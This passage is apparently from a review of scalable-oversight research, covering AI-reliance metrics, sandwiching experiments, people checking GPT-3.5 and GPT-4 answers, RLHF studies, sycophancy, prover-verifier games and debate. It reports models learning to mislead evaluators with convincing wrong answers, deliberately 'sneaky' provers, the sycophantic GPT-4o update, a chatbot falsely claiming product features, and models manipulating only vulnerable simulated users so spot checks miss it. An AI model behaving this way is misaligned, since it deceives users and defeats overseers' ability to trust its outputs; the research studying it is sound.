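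Guo and colleagues avoid this by using a program to group similar inputs. They find the best action for each group in one part of the data and test it on the rest. In the medical example, they tried between 10 and 100 groups and accepted a grouping only if the score dropped by at most about 1% in the test.

Grouping discards information. If the program puts patients with and without a faint shadow in the same group, the ideal reader can't tell them apart, but a radiologist looking at the original images might. People could then beat a benchmark meant to be an upper limit, and a low estimate could result from poor grouping even when there is much to gain. The redundancy result can also fail, since an outline drawn on the original X-ray may reveal details that the group label leaves out. Guo and colleagues advise using the grouped version in the experiment on people as well. That would make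 the comparison fair, but physicians would no longer be doing the real task.

People may also know things that are not in the data, such as how a patient looked in person. Researchers can partly account for this by treating people's earlier judgements as an additional signal.

### What the method shows about human decisions

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier version to existing experiments. Their ideal reader could only choose between a person's own answer and the AI's. They divided people's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. These correspond roughly to acceptance bias and discrimination.

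On the LSAT questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people with AI help achieved complementary performance but realised only a small part of the possible improvement. They followed the AI more often than the ideal reader would have, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, not from following it too often. Explanations that only made people more sceptical would therefore have improved their performance by almost nothing. The main estimates did not group the questions, so they probably overstate how much people could have improved, although a check with grouped questions supported the same conclusions.

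In the early experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal reader gained little from also having people's answers. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown complementary performance, however good the explanations were.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the judgements of 5,524 people who had watched videos and estimated whether they were deepfakes. The participants then saw the prediction of a neural network that was right about 65% of the time, without an explanation of the kind studied here, and could revise their estimates. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available value of information, people's first estimates 15%, and their revised estimates 30%. People would have done better if they had used the predictions more, even though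 they could watch the videos themselves.

The same paper reports a new experiment in which 421 people estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. They could not look up the true prices. Two of the features had uninformative names and altered scales, so people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features and another used only the four clear ones. Both had average errors of about 14%, but the first could have improved people's own estimates more than twice as much. Some participants also saw a table of how much each feature had contributed to the AI's estimate (SHAP), and others saw that table with highlights where the AI had information that people tended to lack. The table below shows by how many percentage points people's average error fell after they saw the AI's estimate.

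| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI using all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI using four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

The researchers emphasise the first row, where the highlights helped. Compared with no explanation, the highlights had a behavioural value of about +1 point with the first AI, but about −1 point with the second. The calculation also failed to predict which AI would help more. The overall difference between the two was not statistically significant, and people who saw no explanation improved slightly more with the AI that had less to add. A high theoretical value shows that people could gain, but they may not.

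### Uncertain payoffs and unknown answers

The results depend on the payoff. In the invented example, the X-ray is worth 0.10 when ε is 0.5. It is worth nothing when ε is 0.8, because even a patient with a shadow has only a 75% chance of disease, which is too low to justify a biopsy. Many oversight tasks have no agreed payoff. For instance, people deciding whether to release an AI system may disagree about how much worse it is to release a dangerous one than to delay a safe one.

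Guo and colleagues address this by repeating the calculation for many payoffs. When the state is a yes or no, any payoff can be built from simple rules that each switch action at one threshold, like ε in the biopsy decision. So if one signal is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much for every payoff. The 2025 paper on complementary information applied this test to five image models that predicted heart dysfunction from chest X-rays. One model's predictions were worth the most at every threshold tested, so a hospital could prefer that model without settling the payoff. Often, though, one signal will be better at some thresholds and worse at others, and people will still have to debate the payoff.

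Every threshold requires the right answers, which researchers can know if they create the cases themselves. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, so they knew which model had produced each text. The auditor had to work this out from a prompt, the model's continuation and descriptions of features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had identified. The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a 2025 language model, so no people took part. Such results apply to real audits only if the flaws that researchers plant resemble the ones auditors look for.

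Audits may also be an exception to the redundancy result. Two models can write the same sentence for different internal reasons. If an explanation reveals those reasons, it can help even an ideal reader who has the prompt and the output, because she is uncertain about the model itself.

Finally, an explanation can change what the reader wants. A commenter on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined an AI that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation made her decision worse as measured by the chance of regret, but she may care about more than regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

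## Non-experts questioning a fallible model

Researchers can study how well people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do by using questions that experts can answer but the supervisors cannot.

### Sandwiching

Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, were the first to try it. It has three parties:

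- **Non-experts** understand the task but lack the knowledge or skill to do it reliably. They try to get right answers out of the model, and to know when they have succeeded.
- **The model** has most of the necessary knowledge, but often gives wrong answers when someone simply asks it.
- **Experts** can tell right answers from wrong ones. They give no help and only check the results at the end.

For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated research and uninformed comment. The group is not allowed to consult doctors or medical texts. Once the group is satisfied with its method, doctors judge the resulting advice, and if the advice is poor, the group tries another method. The goal is a method that works the first time without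 doctors, because no expert will be able to check a system that surpasses all of them.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to users who want software but can't fully specify or check it. Success is measured by how close their results come to what an expert would have achieved.

### Better together than apart

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot from 2022, far weaker than today's models.

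Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. For these, participants could not look anything up. The others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories and articles of about 5,000 words. Participants had the text but only five minutes, not enough to read it all, so they could check only parts of the model's responses.

Five people worked on each task, and each answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The design requires non-experts, so the researchers excluded one person per task who did far better alone than the others and also beat the model. The results come from the remaining four people per task.

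| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either the model or people alone. On MMLU, they said it helped to ask the model for facts and definitions before asking about the question itself. They also asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation between questions so the model would not repeat an earlier mistake. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

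Participants were less successful at judging when their answers were right. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. They also learned the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

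In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) obtained the data and found a pattern that casts doubt on whether the questioning helped. On MMLU, participants who reached the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

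They suggest that many participants on MMLU may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy could beat both the person and the model working alone, even if participants never noticed the model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

A rough calculation shows how much the strategy could achieve. Let *k* be the share of questions people know the answer to, and *m* the model's accuracy. Suppose that people without the model guess among the four options when they don't know the answer, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't.

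- People alone = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4
- Strategy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*
- Gain over the model = *k*(1 − *m*)

On MMLU, people alone scored 57.2%, so *k* is about 43%. The strategy would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, almost exactly what people scored with the model. On QuALITY, *k* is about 31% and the strategy would score 72%, nearly five points below the actual result.

The last formula also shows why the advantage shrinks as models improve. If people know 43% of the answers, the strategy's advantage is 18 points over a model that is right 57% of the time, four points over one that is right 90%, and less than half a point over one that is right 99%. These figures are optimistic, because a better model will also correctly answer more of the questions people can answer, and once it answers all of those correctly, the strategy gains nothing.

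### Four questions for GPT-3.5

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people knew little about the subjects. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. People working alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so even if they had answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, they could have beaten it by only two or three percentage points.

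The non-experts questioned a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes per question. They knew it was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the tips from the 2022 experiment. They could not use any other source. The researchers had asked GPT-3.5 every question beforehand and chosen each person's four questions so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

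After the conversations, participants were right 71% of the time. This was better than the 55% they scored alone but significantly worse than GPT-3.5's 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

When GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants (37.5%) still got the question right, which raised overall accuracy by about nine points compared with copying the model. When its answer was right, about 18% failed to get the question right, which lowered overall accuracy by about 13 points. If we count the remaining cases as acceptances, *H* is about 82%, *F* is 62.5% and *d′* is about 0.6. The conversations gave people some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to outperform a model this accurate.

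Participants' stated probabilities show the same thing. The researchers measured changes in log-odds, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], which is 0 when *p* is 50% and rises by the same amount each time the odds double. The log-odds that participants gave to GPT-3.5's answer rose by an average of 1.51 when it was right, but still rose by 0.80 when it was wrong. These increases would take someone who started at 50% to 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

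The researchers read the 72 conversations after which people answered correctly despite GPT-3.5's original mistake. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer and argued for it. Another 12 involved luck, slips or other sources of the answer. In the remaining 40, people drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. Questioning clearly exposed the error in only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

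### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants first read GPT-3.5's arguments for each of the two options. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The planned tests found no significant benefit, but with 384 answers per group, the margin of error for this difference is at least six points, so the experiment can't rule out a useful improvement.

The arguments did make people more sceptical. The log-odds of GPT-3.5's answer rose by 1.07 among those who had read them and by 1.60 among those who had not. People who had read the arguments were also significantly more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and it used 96 answers per group.

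Yet the arguments led to worse Brier scores, 0.376 compared with 0.329. (These are probably sums over both options, in which case always saying 50% would score 0.50.) Recchia and colleagues point out that the group without the arguments trusted GPT-3.5 more, which helped because the model was usually right.

Participants could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions by imitating their way of questioning. The possible bonus made no detectable difference. Nobody earned it, but one participant's unusually long conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. The researchers suspect that these conversations mainly gave the model more steps to reconsider its answers, as asking it to reason step by step does.

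### Twenty minutes of research

For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited more committed participants: 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The subjects were similar to those in the first study. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4 (2023), and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online without AI for about 20 minutes before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

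| | Participants | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer, then research | 53, approximately | 74% |
| The same, with research questions suggested by GPT-4 | 53, approximately | 73% |
| Research only | 10 | 73% |

None of the groups did better than GPT-4 alone. The suggested research questions were meant to help people find GPT-4's mistakes, but when its answer was wrong, experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers were a separate group, not randomly assigned. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored only 50% and 58%.

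Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This happened even among the 39 participants who earned an extra $15 for every question they got right. The researchers attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, as in the Rome example, and people may have become surer of the answer each time they confirmed one.

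Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it. It can lead an evaluator to accept an answer without checking it, while confirmation bias can mislead even an evaluator who checks carefully. More time for research helps with automation bias but may make confirmation bias worse.

The evidence suggests confirmation bias but is not conclusive. Perhaps online sources tend to mislead everyone on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. To find out, researchers would have to compare how people's beliefs about the same questions change with and without seeing an answer first, and ten people are too few for that.

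If the bias is real, hiding the model's answer will not always prevent it, because evaluators can often guess the answer. For example, someone judging whether a highly capable model is truthful about its own goals already knows its answer, and may expect that answer to be right because the model is right about so much else.

### Beating simple deference

These results suggest testing any oversight method by whether people who use it are more accurate than people who always accept the model's answer. Always accepting the answer takes no effort and has an accuracy of *a*, so a method that can't beat it adds no accuracy, even if people do much better with the method than they do alone.

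For questions with two options, people beat simple deference if they gain more from rejecting wrong answers than they lose from rejecting right ones:

- (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*) > *a*(1 − *H*)

To beat a model that is right 75% of the time, people must reject its wrong answers at more than three times the rate they reject its right ones. The ratio must exceed nine if the model is right 90% of the time, and 99 if it is right 99% of the time. The participants who questioned GPT-3.5 had a ratio of about two. With the same acceptance rates, they would have beaten any model that was right less than about 68% of the time. The 2022 model was right less than 60% of the time when asked directly, which may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

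Current models are much harder to outperform. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices using frontier models from 2025 often scored lower than the models did alone.

A method can still pass the test by choosing which answers people check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used an AI fact-checker from Google DeepMind to judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict, with the level of agreement as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people, who could also search the web.

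The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%, and the combined method reached 89.3% accuracy overall. In a further experiment, 264 people also saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined method to 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

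Showing people only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict as well did not help overall. It made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. After more practice, people working alone had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

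This is a more careful version of answering what one knows and deferring on the rest, in which the AI's confidence determines who answers. It works only as long as people do better than the AI on some questions and the AI's confidence helps identify those questions.

### What still speaks for the 2022 result

Participants in the 2022 experiment did better than they would have by simply deferring to the model. They beat its direct answers by 18 points and the best of its 20 attempts at reasoning by about ten. The reanalysis questions only how they did so.

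It doesn't show that questioning the model was useless either. People presumably send more messages about questions they find difficult, and they are more likely to get those wrong. Longer conversations would then go with wrong answers even if every message helped. To separate the effect of the messages from the difficulty of the questions, researchers would have to randomly assign limits on the number of messages.

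The calculation for the simple strategy also assumes that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on those they can. If the questions people can't answer were harder for the model too, and it got only half of them right, the strategy would have scored about 71% on MMLU. That is four points below the actual result, and questioning might account for the difference.

The participants also had far more practice than those who questioned GPT-3.5. They worked through 100 questions with the model instead of four and found out each time whether they had been right. But the extra practice may not have mattered much, because their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

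The QuALITY result is the better evidence for oversight. People did nearly five points better than the simple strategy predicts, and the reanalysis found no sign that longer conversations were associated with wrong answers. With only four participants, the difference could still be due to chance, but there is good reason to expect it because people could check the model's quotations against the text. By contrast, most people who caught GPT-3.5's errors by questioning it relied on contradictions, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a more consistent or deliberately deceptive model might not contradict itself. People can check quotations even when the model is consistent, although a genuine quotation can still mislead them.

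## Training models on human approval

The people who questioned GPT-3.5 were judging a finished model, but developers also use judgments like theirs to train new models. If people accept some wrong answers, a model trained on their judgments can raise its score either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

### Correctness, approval and a stand-in for approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps:

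1. People rate a language model's outputs or choose between pairs of them.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments.
3. They adjust the language model, over thousands of attempts, so that the reward model scores its outputs more highly. A penalty usually keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

When people choose between outputs A and B, the reward model learns a score *r* for each output:

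- Predicted chance that people prefer A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[*r*(B) − *r*(A)])

The formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B when their scores are equal, and about 88% when A leads by two points. It doesn't account for which answer is correct, so a preference for a convincing wrong answer counts as much as any other.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

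- **Correctness** is what developers want. Establishing it may take experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- **Human approval** is the verdict of a person with limited time.
- **The learned stand-in** is an automatic score that imitates human approval. Training acts on this score alone.

A model can exploit the stand-in without fooling anyone. One earlier summarisation model, for example, earned high automatic scores with barely readable text. Wen and colleagues were more concerned that a stand-in learned from people would have the same weaknesses they do, so a model that exploited it would fool people too.

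### Higher approval, similar correctness

They tested this with Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, two small models from 2023–24 that are far weaker than today's. Llama answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Deepseek-Coder wrote programs to solve competition-style problems.

The researchers tried two reward models for the QuALITY questions. The task-specific one learned from people's evaluations of arguments about those questions, and the general one learned from users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation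 between evaluators (0.63).

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so they could check only part of each one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 problems, and evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

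| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (*F*) | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which reproduces the result, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase.

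We can work out where the extra approvals came from. The share of outputs that people approve is *aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*, and the share they misjudge is *a*(1 − *H*) + (1 − *a*)*F*. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives:

- Right outputs approved, *aH* = (approval − wrong verdicts + *a*) ÷ 2

With the general reward, the share of answers that were both right and approved rose by only (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) ÷ 2 = 0.1 points, so nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval came from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, if correctness stayed the same, the share of answers that were right and approved fell by about five points, and the share that were wrong and approved rose by 11.

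Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the result. Evaluators also spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. The programming result is the least certain, with ten evaluators and a p-value of .049.

After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and seemed better supported, and faulty programs were harder to catch with quick checks. The consistency matters because many of the people who caught GPT-3.5's mistakes did so by noticing contradictions.

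As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people evaluate them on 160 of the problems. These models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the stand-ins. On the reading questions, training had rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer judging by approval would have concluded that the models trained with the stand-ins had made more progress, although they had hardly improved.

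### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found a simpler reason why the models had learned to persuade. During training, the program cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that in some 86–88% of examples the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer. The model being trained usually had to guess, so it could earn more reward mainly by arguing better.

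The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could assess how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. The resulting models showed signs of guessing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5% of cases before RLHF.

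The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, the reading questions with the general reward. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama-2-7B, which could not read such long texts, with Llama-3.1-8B (2024). They also had the model give its reasoning before its answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

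Their results don't fully support their claim that the missing text explains the entire original pattern. When they kept the new model and instructions but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy, but another of their changes was enough to stop the decline. Their test also counts a model as exploiting the reward only if accuracy falls. A model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance would therefore pass, even though it is the kind of model that worried Wen and colleagues.

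The rerun used no human evaluators and, apart from some small checks, did not cover the task-specific reward or programming. It shows that the model's answers improved, but not whether people became better or worse at spotting the remaining errors. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 72% while acceptance of wrong answers still went from 46.7% to 70.2%. People would then accept a wrong answer on about 20% of questions instead of 23%, a slight improvement overall, although each remaining error would be harder to catch.

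In the first version of the critique, from December 2025, Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real evaluators with little time cannot check long passages either. They added that shortened inputs are common in RLHF software and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid them. They still described the effect as unintended, because they had not instructed the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

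The reply is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the judge. It is less convincing about the model that answers the questions, since an evaluator's lack of time is no reason to hide the text from that model. The original paper also called its method standard and, according to Chandna and colleagues, mentioned neither restriction. The control is some evidence that the reward mattered too, because the models trained on correctness improved, but it is unclear whether they saw the same shortened passages.

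The human results are still good evidence that a model can learn to win approval for wrong answers when it can't find the right ones and its judge can't check, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues still think it is clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users instead of paid annotators.

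### Feedback from users

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal. The update was not a controlled experiment, and nobody measured whether users accepted more false claims.

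In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive simulated users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

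In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a chatbot's advice benefited the customer who followed it. The chatbot recommended products, such as televisions, from a table that the customer could not see. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. The score for a suitable product was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1. Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, played the customer and supplied the ratings.

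When these ratings came straight after the conversation, training Llama-2-7B on them steadily raised satisfaction while the value of the purchases fell below zero. In one case, the customer wanted 8K resolution and the trained chatbot falsely said two of the three options had it.

Liang and colleagues then had the simulated customer choose a product and see a simulated outcome before giving a rating. Satisfaction and the value of purchases now rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. Exaggerating can't change the simulated outcome, because the program that generates it doesn't use the chatbot's claims. In a separate online study with people, this method also improved satisfaction and the value of their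 choices.

Training on outcomes in this way requires a person or program that can determine what the outcome would be. This is easy with a table of product features. If nobody can check a model's answer, a simulated outcome is only as reliable as the model that simulates it.

### Solutions that a smaller model can check

Another approach is to train models to write answers that a weak judge can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier, to check. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors.

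The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Kirchner and colleagues call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover always gives a correct solution, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

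Completeness requires the acceptance rates *a* and *H* to both be 100%. Soundness requires *F* to be zero even against the most misleading writer, which is much stricter than requiring a low average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly. Neither people nor small language models do this, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for an approximation.

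They used models from the GPT-4 family (2023) and grade-school maths problems with known answers. Each round of the game had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover it earned them for convincing incorrect ones.

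The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions as well, so the same tricks became less effective.

For the most successful version of the game, let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

- Reward = *v* if *v* is above zero and the solution suits the role
- Reward = −*v* if *v* is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
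- Reward = −1 if *v* is zero or below

A helpful prover loses reward for a convincing wrong answer, whereas RLHF would reward it. When the prover was rewarded for the verifier's score alone, its accuracy dropped below 20% because early verifiers were so easy to exploit. The prover could see the whole problem, so missing information can't explain the result, although the verifier was a small model rather than a person.

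The game worked when the verifier had used roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training computation. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers had not tuned every setting, but a judge may be too weak for the method to work. This could become a problem if the judge is a person and the prover far exceeds human ability.

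### Human readers and the legibility tax

Seventy-five contractors judged whether solutions were correct, and the researchers excluded four who did no better than chance. The contractors saw the problem and could check the reasoning in their heads, but had only 45 seconds and no calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments, with correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the prover for correctness alone made it more accurate but harder to follow. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People took longer to judge them and made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less heavily trained versions. People judged solutions from the game's helpful prover faster and more accurately from round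 to round. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, even though the helpful prover solved many more problems.

Half of the solutions were wrong in every condition, so people could not have improved by accepting everything. Their improvement is therefore better evidence that they could tell correct solutions from wrong ones than a rise in approval would be.

The paper's abstract also says that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. That finding comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers suspect that learning or fatigue affected the result.

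Making solutions more legible reduced accuracy. The game's prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, and achieved about half of the possible improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

Whether greater legibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on what readers do with the solutions. The 60% prover gives wrong answers twice as often as the 80% prover (40% against 20%), so readers will accept fewer wrong answers from it only if they accept less than half as large a share of them. If the near-doubling of readers' errors applied equally to wrong solutions, they would accept roughly as many wrong answers from either prover. This estimate is rough because the published summary doesn't separate *H* from *F*, but it shows that more legible solutions do not automatically leave readers with fewer false beliefs.

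The method also needs correct answers during training, so researchers can't apply it directly to questions that nobody can answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to other problems, but they tested only one fairly easy set.

### Separating the solver from the writer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the legibility tax might shrink if one model solved the problem and another wrote up the solution. Kim and Lee tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). They trained a solver for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. They also gave a "sneaky" translator the right answer so that it could avoid that answer and argue for a wrong one.

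The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7B (2023) and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B (2024), all far weaker than current models.

| | Accuracy on grade-school maths |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the comparison with the ordinary game may overstate the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could also have lowered its accuracy.

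Keeping the solver's accuracy is only half of the goal, and Kim and Lee did not test the other half with people. They report that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also measures legibility without people, using text properties such as length and repetition, and whether a weaker model can continue partly finished reasoning. None of these measures shows whether a person would catch more mistakes.

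That matters particularly for this design because the translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, which here was 43% of the time. In theory, the verifier rejects solutions with wrong answers. A person might accept them, since each would be a tidy solution written afterwards by a different model, much like the one-sided explanations in the exam experiment.

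## Judging debates between AI models

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and respond to each other, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. Each AI looks for mistakes in the other's argument, whereas people who questioned GPT-3.5 had to find its mistakes themselves.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. An AI that explains its answer to someone who can't check it loses nothing by leaving out a fact that weakens its case. In a debate, it may lose by leaving that fact out, because the opponent gains by bringing it up. In the Rome example, an opponent could have pointed out that Minneapolis has colder winters than London but lies further south. The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The two-sided explanations of exam problems lacked this competition because one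 model wrote both sides.

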